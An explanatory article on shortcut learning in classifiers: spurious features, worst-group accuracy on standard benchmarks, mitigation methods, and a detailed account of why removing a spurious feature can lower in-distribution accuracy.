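# Mitigations for shortcut learning and their cost in in-distribution accuracy

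## What is a shortcut, and how is its effect measured?

Shortcut learning is a machine-learning model's reliance on a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change. The usual setting is classification, in which a model learns from human-labelled examples to assign one of a few labels to an input, such as a photograph or a pair of sentences. Researchers have devised many methods to reduce this reliance, but some also lower the model's accuracy on ordinary test data. Anyone who wants to use these methods therefore needs to know how large that loss is and where it comes from.

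Shortcut learning had several earlier names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to its questioners' faces. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected cases of it under the current name. In one of these cases, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

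### A bird and a sentence

Suppose a classifier has to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds, and most waterbirds in the training photographs have water behind them. The rule "water in the background means waterbird" then classifies most photographs correctly without using the bird itself, but it misclassifies a gull in a forest.

The language example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models solve this task by word overlap, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge",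 it contains the same words but no longer entails the hypothesis. In the training set they examined, 2,158 examples fitted the rule and 261 contradicted it.

The bird's beak and plumage are core features, which determine the label even when the background changes. The background is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not help define it. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious feature, works on the training distribution, and fails when the feature no longer correlates with the label.

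*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls these correlations spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition on the task. Someone must specify which input features are relevant to the task, and any correlation between the label and the other features is spurious, even a perfect one. If the task were to classify habitats rather than birds, the background would be the core feature and the bird the spurious one. Some spurious correlations exist in the world (waterbirds do live near water), while others arise in data collection, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures.

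The training data alone may not distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network could classify these images perfectly using either shape or position. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to random guessing on test images where position no longer indicated the shape.

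### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data, which developers usually obtain by splitting one collection at random. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data in which the association between cue and label is weaker, absent or reversed. The two can move in opposite directions. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on versions of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, in which they increasingly correlated the JPEG compression setting with the object in the picture. As the correlation grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images compressed by the same scheme and fell on the original test images. The differences in compression are largely invisible to people.

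A finer measure divides the test data into groups, each holding the examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature. The bird task has four: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the data and the model has accuracy $a_g$ on it, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\, a_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g.$$

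A small $p_g$ can hide a very low $a_g$. Suppose the cue agrees with the label in 900 of 1,000 cases. One model uses only the cue. Another uses only core features, which are somewhat noisy, and is right 85% of the time whether or not the cue agrees with the label.

| Model | Cue agrees (900 cases) | Cue disagrees (100 cases) | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 900 right (100%) | 0 right (0%) | 900 right (90%) |
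| Core features only | 765 right (85%) | 85 right (85%) | 850 right (85%) |

The core-feature model is far more robust than the cue-only model, but its average accuracy is five points lower, so a developer who compared only the averages would choose the cue-only model. If the cue agrees with the label in a share $q$ of new cases, the cue-only model has accuracy $q$, so it is less accurate than the core-feature model once $q$ drops below 0.85. At $q = 0.5$ it does no better than chance, and at $q = 0.1$ it is wrong in nine cases out of ten. Ignoring the cue lowers average accuracy here because the example makes the cue the better predictor, but Khani and Liang showed in 2021 that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy in other situations too.

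### The test beds

Research on this trade-off often uses the same four datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built one of them, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so only 56 waterbirds appear on land.

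CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces, and the task is to classify hair as blond or dark. Gender is the spurious feature, and blond men are the rare group.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits coloured red or green, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. The colour predicts it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training sets, but 10% of the time in the test set.

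MNLI (also written MultiNLI) is a large set of sentence pairs for natural language inference, most of which paid crowd workers produced. McCoy and colleagues generated HANS, a challenge set to go with MNLI, from templates. It has 30,000 pairs, and word overlap gives the wrong answer in half of them.

Sagawa and colleagues measured how well standard training, without shortcut mitigation, performs on three of these datasets. Their MNLI groups are based on negation words such as "never" and "nothing", which often accompany contradictions. This is a different cue from the one in HANS.

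| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

If the worst group on CelebA is the smallest one, it makes up less than 1% of the data, so a 59% error rate there lowers average accuracy by only half a percentage point. Training accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because the same models correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in their worst group. They had fitted the exceptions individually without learning a rule that generalized to new ones.

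How average accuracy is computed matters when comparing Waterbirds results across papers. The test set shows each type of bird equally often on land and on water, so Sagawa and colleagues weight the group accuracies by each group's share of the training set to get an in-distribution average. A plain average over the same test images would be lower for any model that relies on the background.

The effect is starker on HANS. BERT, then a leading language model, scored about 84% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs where the overlap rules fail, the four models in the study mostly scored below 10%, when guessing would give 50%. BERT was right on 39% of one type of pair that uses conjunctions, and on none of the pairs that swap subject and object. The sentences are hard for people too, and crowd workers scored only 76%. But the workers did equally well whether or not entailment was the right answer, so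 difficulty alone does not explain why the models' errors were concentrated on pairs where it was wrong.

Colored MNIST is the closest real counterpart to the 90/85 example. Standard training reached 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A model given only grey digits reached 73.5% and 73.0%, respectively. Removing colour lowered accuracy by 14 points on the training distribution and raised it by 56 on the reversed one. The true drop is probably a little smaller than 14 points, because colour alone can give only about 85%, so part of the 87.4% must come from fitting individual training images.

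### Why standard training favours easy cues

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a model until its average loss on the training examples is as small as possible. This goal doesn't require the model to recognise a bird by the bird rather than by its background. If a cue predicts the right label for 95 examples in 100, the exceptions add little to the average loss. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the most common loss function, encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. A model may also be able to handle many of the exceptions with a second shortcut and keep the first. Of the 261 MNLI examples that contradict the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, which the model can use as a cue.

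A network may rely on a feature that is easy to extract even when another feature predicts the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). The researchers generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was right 85% of the time, then made the shortcut's signal 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias. In a similar test with images, a classifier relied too heavily on the colour of a large circle, even when the colour of a smaller square predicted the label better. Backgrounds fill many pixels, which may be why they are such common shortcuts.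 When cues were equally valid, networks in the experiments of *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) tended to pick up colour before orientation.

When the shortcut is the weaker predictor and the model uses it only because it is easy to extract, mitigation that reduces this reliance should raise accuracy even in distribution. In the 90/85 example, the shortcut is the stronger predictor, so a model that stops using it has to lose some in-distribution accuracy.

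Would more data help? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer by treating training as data compression. In their account the learner settles on the model with the smallest total of two costs: the bits needed to describe the model, $L$, and the excess bits per label, $D$, multiplied by the number of examples, $N$. A complex core-feature model then replaces a simple shortcut once

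$$N > \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{core}}}.$$

So more data helps if the core features predict the label better than the shortcut does. In the 90/85 example they predict it worse, because the core-feature model needs about 0.61 bits per label and the cue-only model about 0.47. The denominator is therefore negative, and no amount of data from the same distribution will reverse the preference. The theory also predicts an upper limit on how much data helps, because with enough data the learner moves on to complex cues that are specific to the training environments and, like the shortcut, fail elsewhere. Neural networks followed the predicted sequence on a variant of Colored MNIST, though digits with planted cues are much cleaner than most real data.

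### Where a mitigation acts and what it requires

Steinmann and colleagues sort mitigations by whether they act on the dataset, on the model, or at inference, when the finished model is in use. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, divide them into data-centric and model-centric methods and treat changes to the model's internal representation as a separate class. Together the two schemes suggest four places to intervene.

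| Place | Typical methods | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Rebalancing groups, masking the cue, adding counterexamples | A named cue, and often its value or position in each training example |
| Training objective | Minimising the worst group's loss, down-weighting easy examples, regularisation, extra tasks | Group labels, labels for the extra task, or an assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn |
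| Representation | Adversarial training, separating the cue from the rest | A label for the cue or for the source of each example |
| Output | Correcting intermediate concepts, changing a language model's prompt | A named cue at the time of use |

Changing the data is the most direct approach, since a model cannot learn a correlation that has been removed. But refining a dataset removes only the biases that someone has recognised, as Du, He and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*.

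Methods that change the training objective leave the correlation in the data but change how much the model can lower its loss by using it. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Sagawa and colleagues) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, so it needs a group label for every training example, though not for test examples. Other methods avoid group labels by first training a bias-only model, which is deliberately weak so that it captures little besides the shortcut, and then giving less weight to the examples that this model classifies easily. This works only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the core features, and Steinmann and colleagues complain that papers in the field rarely state such assumptions.

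Adversarial training acts on the representation, the list of numbers into which a network converts its input before it classifies. One classifier predicts the label from these numbers while another tries to predict the cue, and the network adjusts them to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cue}},$$

so that the label stays easy to read off and the cue becomes hard to. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second aim counts against the first. Debiasing by other routes need not clear the cue out of the representation at all: Mendelson and Belinkov found in 2021 that debiased language models encoded the bias in a more accessible form.

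The boundaries between these places are loose. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues tested on Colored MNIST, is a method for finding predictors that work equally well in several environments, such as different hospitals. Steinmann and colleagues classify it under the dataset because someone must first split the data into environments, while Müller and Berens list it under both of their headings.

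Evaluation also uses knowledge of the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues tuned their Waterbirds models on a balanced validation set. They warn that tuning for the worst group could be harder and noisier with a skewed set, which is what most developers would have. Mitigations are usually tested by measuring accuracy on data without the known shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues point out that a model may stop using that shortcut but come to rely on another that nobody has identified, which this test will not detect.

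## Why can removing a spurious feature lower accuracy?

In the 90/85 example, a model that ignores the cue loses five points because its core features are noisy. Another known cause of loss is that removing a cue can damage the core features. Khani and Liang (2021), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proved that when a model has more features than training examples, accuracy can fall even if the core features determine the label exactly and removing the cue leaves them intact. They measured average losses of about one point in small experiments.

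### Noisy core features

A cue is useful whenever the core features leave some doubt about the answer. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, worked this out for linear regression, using university admission as an example. An applicant's knowledge determines how well they will do, but the university sees only a noisy test score and perhaps the name of the applicant's school.

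Suppose half the applicants come from each of two schools. Ability averages 0 at the first school and 4 at the second, with a variance of 1 within each, and the test adds random error with a variance of 1. The best estimate of an applicant's ability is then halfway between the test score and the school's average. An applicant who scores 2 gets an estimate of 1 at the first school and 3 at the second. The mean squared error over all applicants is 0.5. If the university deletes the school's name, the best linear estimate for a score of 2 is 2 at either school, and the mean squared error over all applicants rises to 0.83. If the test had no error, the school's name would not improve the estimate.

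A better test would close this gap, but more applicants would not, because both figures already assume unlimited data. Removing the school's name also gives two applicants of equal ability the same estimate on average, instead of different ones, but the university then underestimates the second school's applicants as a group.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models that used every available feature with models that used only features that almost certainly influence the outcome. They tested both on 16 prediction tasks with real tabular data about health, employment, education and politics. The models with every feature were more accurate in all 16 tasks, both on the original population and on a new one. The causal feature sets were often small (4 of 25 features for diabetes, 5 of 7,491 for hospital mortality), so they left out a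 lot of information.

This is a good argument against routinely discarding informative features. It applies less to known shortcuts, because a non-causal feature need not be a shortcut. High blood pressure, for example, can result from diabetes and is a sensible basis for predicting it. The populations also may not have differed enough for causal features to predict better. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy on new data only after a strong shift.

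In language tasks, a feature that looks spurious may be needed to predict the label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label, such as punctuation in a review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as negation words. The word "not" doesn't determine on its own whether two sentences contradict each other, but it affects the answer. Even an ideal model has to use such a feature, so removing it must lower accuracy.

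### Removal that damages core features

A spurious feature is easy to delete when it has its own column in a table, but many are not stored separately from other information. A post by Khani on the Stanford AI Lab blog gives the example of a photograph in a sport-recognition task, where removing information about gender also damaged the image of the lifting equipment (the weights and bar), which a model could use to recognize the sport.

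Removing a cue from a network's representation can lower accuracy in the same way. Iterative null-space projection, a common removal method, trains a linear classifier to predict the cue from the representation, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until the cue is no longer predictable. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that when the cue and the label are correlated, this classifier also puts some weight on features of the label. It may do so even when the cue's own features predict the cue perfectly, because the extra features can widen the margin between its decision boundary and the nearest examples. Deleting the classifier's direction then removes part of the information the main task needs, and each further projection removes more until none is left.

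One study trained classifiers that did not use the spurious cue, so a sound removal method should have left them unchanged. One classifier detected contradictions in MNLI, with negation words as the cue. Null-space projection eventually reduced it to guessing at every nonzero correlation tested between the cue and the label. On two tasks with Twitter data, accuracy fell below 60%.

Stopping the treatment early is not a safe alternative. In a synthetic text task where the cue and the label agreed 80% of the time, the classifier depended more on the cue when accuracy first dropped than it had before treatment. At that point, changing the cue moved the predicted probability by about 25 points. Adversarial training also made a clean MNLI classifier start to use negation.

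Joshi and colleagues used null-space projection to remove word overlap and, separately, punctuation from a model's representation. Task accuracy dropped sharply as they removed overlap but hardly changed when they removed punctuation. They attribute the difference to the projection also destroying features that combine overlap with other information. A large drop in accuracy after removal is therefore poor evidence that a model was using a shortcut, since the method may have deleted information the model was right to use.

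### A loss without noise or damage

Khani and Liang excluded both causes by construction. In their setting, each example has a vector $z$ of $d$ core features. The target, $y = \theta^\top z$, and the cue, $s = \beta^\top z$, are both exact weighted sums of these features. The cue therefore adds no information to $z$, and deleting it leaves $z$ intact. Khani and Liang compare a core model, which predicts $y$ from $z$ alone, with a full model, which uses both $z$ and $s$.

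There are fewer training examples than core features, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Khani and Liang choose the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution, and this choice is why the spurious feature affects the model. Earlier work suggests that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to reach this solution.

In a simple case, two core features have true weights $(2, 2)$ and a cue has weights $(1, a)$. The only training example is $z = (1, 0)$, with $y = 2$ and $s = 1$. Fitting this example with the core model requires a weight of 2 on the first feature, and the smallest solution sets the second weight to 0, so the model learns $(2, 0)$, with a sum of squares of 4.

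The full model can split the work. It puts a weight of 1 on the first feature and 1 on the cue, which also gives $1 + 1 = 2$, but with a sum of squares of only 2. Since the cue equals $z_1 + a z_2$, the full model's predictions are

$$z_1 + s = z_1 + (z_1 + a z_2) = 2z_1 + a z_2.$$

So it acts like a model with weights $(2, a)$. The training example contained no information about the second feature, and the cue has filled the gap with a guess. For the test case $z = (1, 1)$, the right answer is 4 and the core model predicts 2, a squared error of 4. The full model's result depends on $a$:

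| $a$ | Full model acts as | Prediction for (1, 1) | Squared error | Effect of removing the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (2, −2) | 0 | 16 | Helps |
| 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | None |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | Hurts |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | Hurts |
| 4 | (2, 4) | 6 | 4 | None |
| 5 | (2, 5) | 7 | 9 | Helps |

In general, the squared error is $4z_2^2$ for the core model and $(2-a)^2 z_2^2$ for the full model. As long as the second feature varies in the test data, removing the cue increases the error when $a$ lies strictly between 0 and 4. Using the core model amounts to assuming that the second feature has a weight of 0, which is less accurate here than $a = 1$ or $a = 2$.

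### Seen and unseen directions

The general case works the same way. Let the rows of the matrix $Z$ be the core features of the training examples. The directions in the span of these rows are seen, and the directions perpendicular to them are unseen. The matrix $\Pi = Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z$ keeps the seen part of any vector, and $I - \Pi$ keeps the unseen part. The core model learns $\Pi\theta$, which is correct in the seen directions and zero in the unseen ones.

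If the full model gives the cue a weight $w$, the core features have to account for the remainder, $y - ws = (\theta - w\beta)^\top z$. The smallest weights that do this are $\Pi(\theta - w\beta)$. The full model therefore chooses $w$ to minimise

$$\lVert \Pi\theta - w\,\Pi\beta \rVert^2 + w^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\theta^\top \Pi \beta}{1 + \beta^\top \Pi \beta}.$$

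The numerator measures how much the target and the cue agree in the seen directions. In the two-feature example, the numerator and denominator are both 2, so $w = 1$ as before.

Multiplying the cue by a constant greater than 1 also increases its influence on the predictions, even though it adds no information. A smaller weight now has the same effect, so a model trained to keep its weights small relies on the cue more. This fits the finding of Hermann and colleagues that networks over-rely on features with a strong signal.

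Replacing $s$ by $\beta^\top z$ shows that the full model acts like one with weights $\Pi\theta + w(I-\Pi)\beta$. It agrees with the core model in the seen directions, where both are exactly right. In the unseen directions the core model has zero and the full model has $w$ times the cue's weights. Write $u = (I-\Pi)\theta$ and $v = (I-\Pi)\beta$ for the unseen parts of the target and the cue, and $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ for the matrix that records how the core features vary in the test data. The mean squared errors are

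$$E_{\text{core}} = u^\top \Sigma u, \qquad E_{\text{full}} = (u - wv)^\top \Sigma\, (u - wv),$$

and their difference is

$$E_{\text{full}} - E_{\text{core}} = w^2\, v^\top \Sigma v - 2w\, u^\top \Sigma v.$$

Removing the cue hurts when this difference is negative. If the cue varies in the unseen directions at all, that means

$$w \text{ lies strictly between } 0 \text{ and } 2c, \qquad c = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{v^\top \Sigma v}.$$

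This is equivalent to Khani and Liang's main result, their Proposition 1, which they state as one condition on signs and another on sizes. The number $c$ is the weight on the cue that would minimise the test error. The core model uses a weight of 0 and the full model uses $w$, so the model whose weight is closer to $c$ has the lower test error. However, $w$ depends only on the seen directions, while $c$ depends only on the unseen ones. Keeping the cue therefore lowers the test error if the relation between cue and target in the training examples also holds, at least roughly, in the variation that those examples missed.

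Because $\Sigma$ depends on who or what is in the test data, removal can help one group and hurt another. Add a third feature, so that the true weights are $(2, 2, 2)$, the cue's weights are $(1, 2, -2)$ and the only training example is $(1, 0, 0)$. The core model learns $(2, 0, 0)$ and the full model acts as $(2, 2, -2)$, which is right about the second feature and badly wrong about the third. The errors are

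$$E_{\text{core}} = 4(\Sigma_{22} + 2\Sigma_{23} + \Sigma_{33}), \qquad E_{\text{full}} = 16\,\Sigma_{33},$$

so removal hurts when $\Sigma_{22} + 2\Sigma_{23} > 3\Sigma_{33}$. A group that varies mostly in the second feature loses from the removal, and a group that varies mostly in the third gains. (The text of the paper has these two groups the wrong way round, but its own error formula gives this order.)

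All of this concerns test data in which the cue still follows from the core features. Khani and Liang prove that when the cue can be changed independently, the full model's worst-case error over the cue's possible values is at least as high as the core model's error, because one of those values always makes the two models' predictions equal.

### Why balanced data gives no guarantee

A popular precaution is to collect data in which every label occurs equally often with every value of the cue. The cue then can't predict the label by itself, and one might expect the full model to ignore it. But the weight on the cue also depends on the core features. In terms of the training data, with $S$ as the list of cue values and $Y$ as the list of targets,

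$$w = \frac{S^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Y}{1 + S^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} S}.$$

Balance makes the plain sum of the products $s \cdot y$ zero. The formula contains a different sum, in which $(ZZ^\top)^{-1}$ changes how much each example counts. If the training examples are perpendicular to one another, it simply divides each product by the squared length of that example's core features. Here is a perfectly balanced set of four:

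| Target $y$ | Cue $s$ | Squared length of $z$ | $s \cdot y$ | $s \cdot y$ divided by squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | −0.25 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | −0.25 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | | **Sum** | **0** | **1.5** |

The weight on the cue is $1.5 / (1 + 2.5) \approx 0.43$, although the cue and the target are independent. The cue happens to agree with the target in the first and last examples, where the core features are faint. Fitting these examples with core features alone takes large weights, so using the cue reduces the required weights most there.

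Whether this weight does harm also depends on the unseen directions. Khani and Liang take any list of cue values and any list of targets, provided neither is a multiple of the other, and show how to construct a training set and two test sets that all share those lists. Removing the cue lowers the error on one test set and raises it on the other. So a developer who looks only at the labels and cue values can't tell whether removing the cue will raise or lower the error. The proof requires at least four core features and fewer examples than features. It shows only that such cases exist, so it doesn't establish that balancing usually fails.

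Removing the cue can raise the error even if the target and the cue depend on entirely separate core features, as a bird's species and its background seem to. In the special case where the core features in the test data are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, removal never raises the error. The target's and the cue's weights then have zero overlap when summed over all directions, so any agreement in the seen directions is offset by an equal disagreement in the unseen ones, and the full model extrapolates with the wrong sign. If the cue is instead just a multiple of the target, the full model always extrapolates with the right sign, and removing the cue never helps.

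Removing one of several cues can also make the model rely more on those that remain, which can increase its error on some features. Let the true weights be $(2, 2, 2)$ again, with two cues whose weights are $(1, -3, 0)$ and $(1, 0, -3)$, and let the training example be $(1, 0, 0)$. With both cues available, the smallest solution puts a weight of 2/3 on each cue, and the model's effective weights are $(2, -2, -2)$. If the developer removes the second cue, the first takes over part of its weight, rising to 1, and the effective weights become $(2, -3, 0)$. The error in the third weight falls from 4 to 2, but the error in the second rises from 4 to 5. Khani and Liang relate this to earlier findings that making an image model robust against one type of noise can leave it more vulnerable to others.

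### Average losses and group results

Real classifiers are not noiseless linear regressions, so Khani and Liang also ran experiments on three datasets. They repeated each one 50 times.

Double-MNIST places two handwritten digits side by side. The task is to name the left digit, and the cue is the label of the right digit, which matches the left in about 90% of cases. For CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is wearing lipstick, and the cue is whether they are wearing earrings. Both experiments used 1,000 labelled examples and a network with one hidden layer of 128 units.

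In these two datasets, the cue was an extra input alongside the image, so removing it left the right-hand digit and the earrings visible in the images. This matches the theory, where the core features determine the cue, but it is a much milder change than editing the earrings out of a photograph.

The third dataset consists of Wikipedia comments that human raters labelled as toxic or not. The cues are 17 identity terms, such as "gay", "black" and "young", which a placeholder replaces in the core model's input. Khani and Liang used 500 of the roughly 11,000 comments that contain one of these terms as labelled examples for a logistic regression on word frequencies.

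| Dataset and group | Share of data | Full model | Core model | Core model with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Double-MNIST, all** | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Same digit twice | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Different digits | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| **CelebA, all** | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
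| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| **Toxic comments, all** | 100% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

Removing the cue lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points on Double-MNIST, 1.0 on CelebA and 1.1 on the comments. These drops are small but much larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.1 points.

Accuracy changed much more in some groups than it did on average. On CelebA, it rose by 26 points for people who wear only earrings and fell by 11 for people who wear both. Weighted by group size, gains in two groups added about 2.5 points to the average, and losses in the other two subtracted about 3.5. The net loss of one point therefore depends heavily on the mix of people in the test set. If all four groups counted equally, the core model would be more accurate, at 77.6% against 73.3%.

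The full model also relied heavily on the extra input. Its accuracy fell to 47.3% on Double-MNIST, 66.7% on CelebA and 74.9% on the comments when Khani and Liang gave each example the least favourable value of that input. The core model's accuracy can't change in this test. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, the researchers tuned a multiplier for the earrings input, so the CelebA figure partly reflects a design choice.

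An experiment on CelebA also tested the prediction about several cues. A model with both hair colour and earrings as extra inputs lost 15.4 points when the earrings value changed, compared with 16.8 points without hair colour. Accuracy for people who wear only earrings dropped from 37.0% to 33.3%. The effect is in the predicted direction but modest.

Khani and Liang divided the toxic and non-toxic comments by identity term, which gives 34 groups. Removing the terms reduced the largest accuracy gap between groups from 70.1 to 28.4 points for toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points for non-toxic ones. The biggest changes were for comments containing the word "gay". The filter wrongly flagged far fewer of the non-toxic ones, where accuracy rose by 19 points, but missed many more of the toxic ones, where accuracy fell by 40 points.

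This dataset is a weaker test of the new explanation than the other two. Replacing an identity term with a placeholder may hide which group a comment was about, and Khani and Liang note that some comments are toxic with one identity term and harmless with another. For those comments, the remaining words don't determine the label, which is the old problem of noisy core features. Khani and Liang also found questionable labels, such as a toxic label for the phrase "username is gay". A model that reproduces such labels is counted as correct on the test set.

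### Getting the accuracy back with unlabelled data

If the core model loses accuracy because it predicts poorly in the unseen directions, more examples in those directions should help, even without human labels. Khani and Liang adapted robust self-training, which others had developed to counter adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that mislead a model. They trained the full model on the labelled data, used it to predict labels for a large unlabelled set, and then used both sets to train a model without the cue.

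In the two-feature example, suppose there is an unlabelled case $(0, 1)$ whose cue value is $a$. The full model labels it $a$. A core model fitted to both this case and the original one learns the weights $(2, a)$, so it makes the same predictions as the full model without using the cue. Khani and Liang prove that this always holds in their linear setting if there are more independent unlabelled examples than core features.

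With about 50,000 unlabelled images, self-training recovered all the lost accuracy on Double-MNIST and 0.7 of the 1.0 points lost on CelebA. On the comments, with a little over 10,000 unlabelled examples, it recovered 0.6 of the 1.1 points lost. Khani and Liang attribute part of the remaining loss to comments that can't be judged without the identity term.

If the self-trained model makes the same predictions as the full model, it also makes the same mistakes, including those that removing the cue would have corrected. This nearly happened on Double-MNIST, where accuracy on pairs of different digits rose from 53.4% to 64.1% when the cue was removed, but fell back to 56.7% with self-training. On CelebA, the self-trained model kept almost all of the core model's gains for the smaller groups, which is better than the theory predicts, and Khani and Liang don't explain why. They also don't report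 results for a core model trained on its own predicted labels, so some of the improvement may come from training on 50 times as many images.

The Stanford AI Lab post gives a remedy for each cause of lost accuracy. Noisy core features need better measurements, such as sharper images. If removal damages the core features, the remedy is a more precise removal method. More varied training data, labeled or unlabeled, helps only with losses in the unseen directions, so a developer who misdiagnoses the cause may spend money on data that can't help.

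### How far does the result reach?

The theorem is proved only for noiseless linear models with fewer examples than features. The experiments supporting it used labelled sets of 500 to 1,000 examples and models that were small even in 2021. The theory implies that the loss should shrink as training examples cover more directions in feature space, and on Double-MNIST the gap between the two models did shrink as Khani and Liang added data. With a large, varied dataset, the loss from this cause alone should therefore be less than one point. Rare groups are probably an exception, because even a huge dataset can contain few examples of them.

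Bombari and Mondelli (2025) show in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that the effect can occur even when there are at least as many examples as features. They study linear regression with noisy labels and a ridge penalty, a term in the training loss that discourages large weights. To measure reliance on the cue, they combine, for example, the blue background of a boat image with an unrelated foreground, like a truck, and check whether the model's output still varies with the boat image's label.

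With more examples than features and no penalty, the model's expected reliance on the spurious cue is zero. A moderate ridge penalty lowers the test loss because the model fits less of the noise, but it also makes the model rely partly on the cue. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough examples per feature and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the model with the lowest in-distribution loss uses the cue to some extent, and a slightly larger penalty would increase that reliance.

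Bombari and Mondelli also connect this result to larger models. A random-features model, a simple stand-in for a neural network, behaves like linear regression with a penalty on large weights when it has far more parameters than training examples, even without an explicit penalty. A bias toward small weights therefore seems enough to make a redundant cue useful. The cue helps only on in-distribution data. Bombari and Mondelli show that when the core features and the cue vary independently, relying more on the cue raises the lowest loss the model can achieve.

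In experiments with neural networks, spurious features sometimes help and sometimes hurt. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) found that they hurt generalisation only when they were easier for the model to learn than the core features. If so, removing one that is harder to learn risks lowering accuracy for little gain. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports that spurious features corrected mistakes for some classes of image and caused them for others, and warns against removing them completely. *Complexity Matters* (2024) also found that networks kept substantial weights on a strongly correlated spurious feature even after they had confidently learned the core feature.

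Accuracy may also fall for a reason that Khani and Liang's account doesn't cover. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) found that a small amount of bias in the training data improved accuracy even on a fair test set. The proposed explanation is that an easy cue helps gradient descent find a better solution early on and becomes harmful only once it overpowers the core features. If this conjecture is right, a cue can be useful during training even if the finished model would do better without it.

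Much larger models show a similar trade-off. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two vision-language models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on sets with a growing share of images that contain misleading cues. Accuracy rose on new types of misleading cue and fell on ordinary images. The fine-tuning did not involve deleting a cue, so the unseen directions of the linear theory do not obviously explain the trade-off. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned models had learned shortcuts of their own.

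## What does regularisation suppress besides the shortcut?

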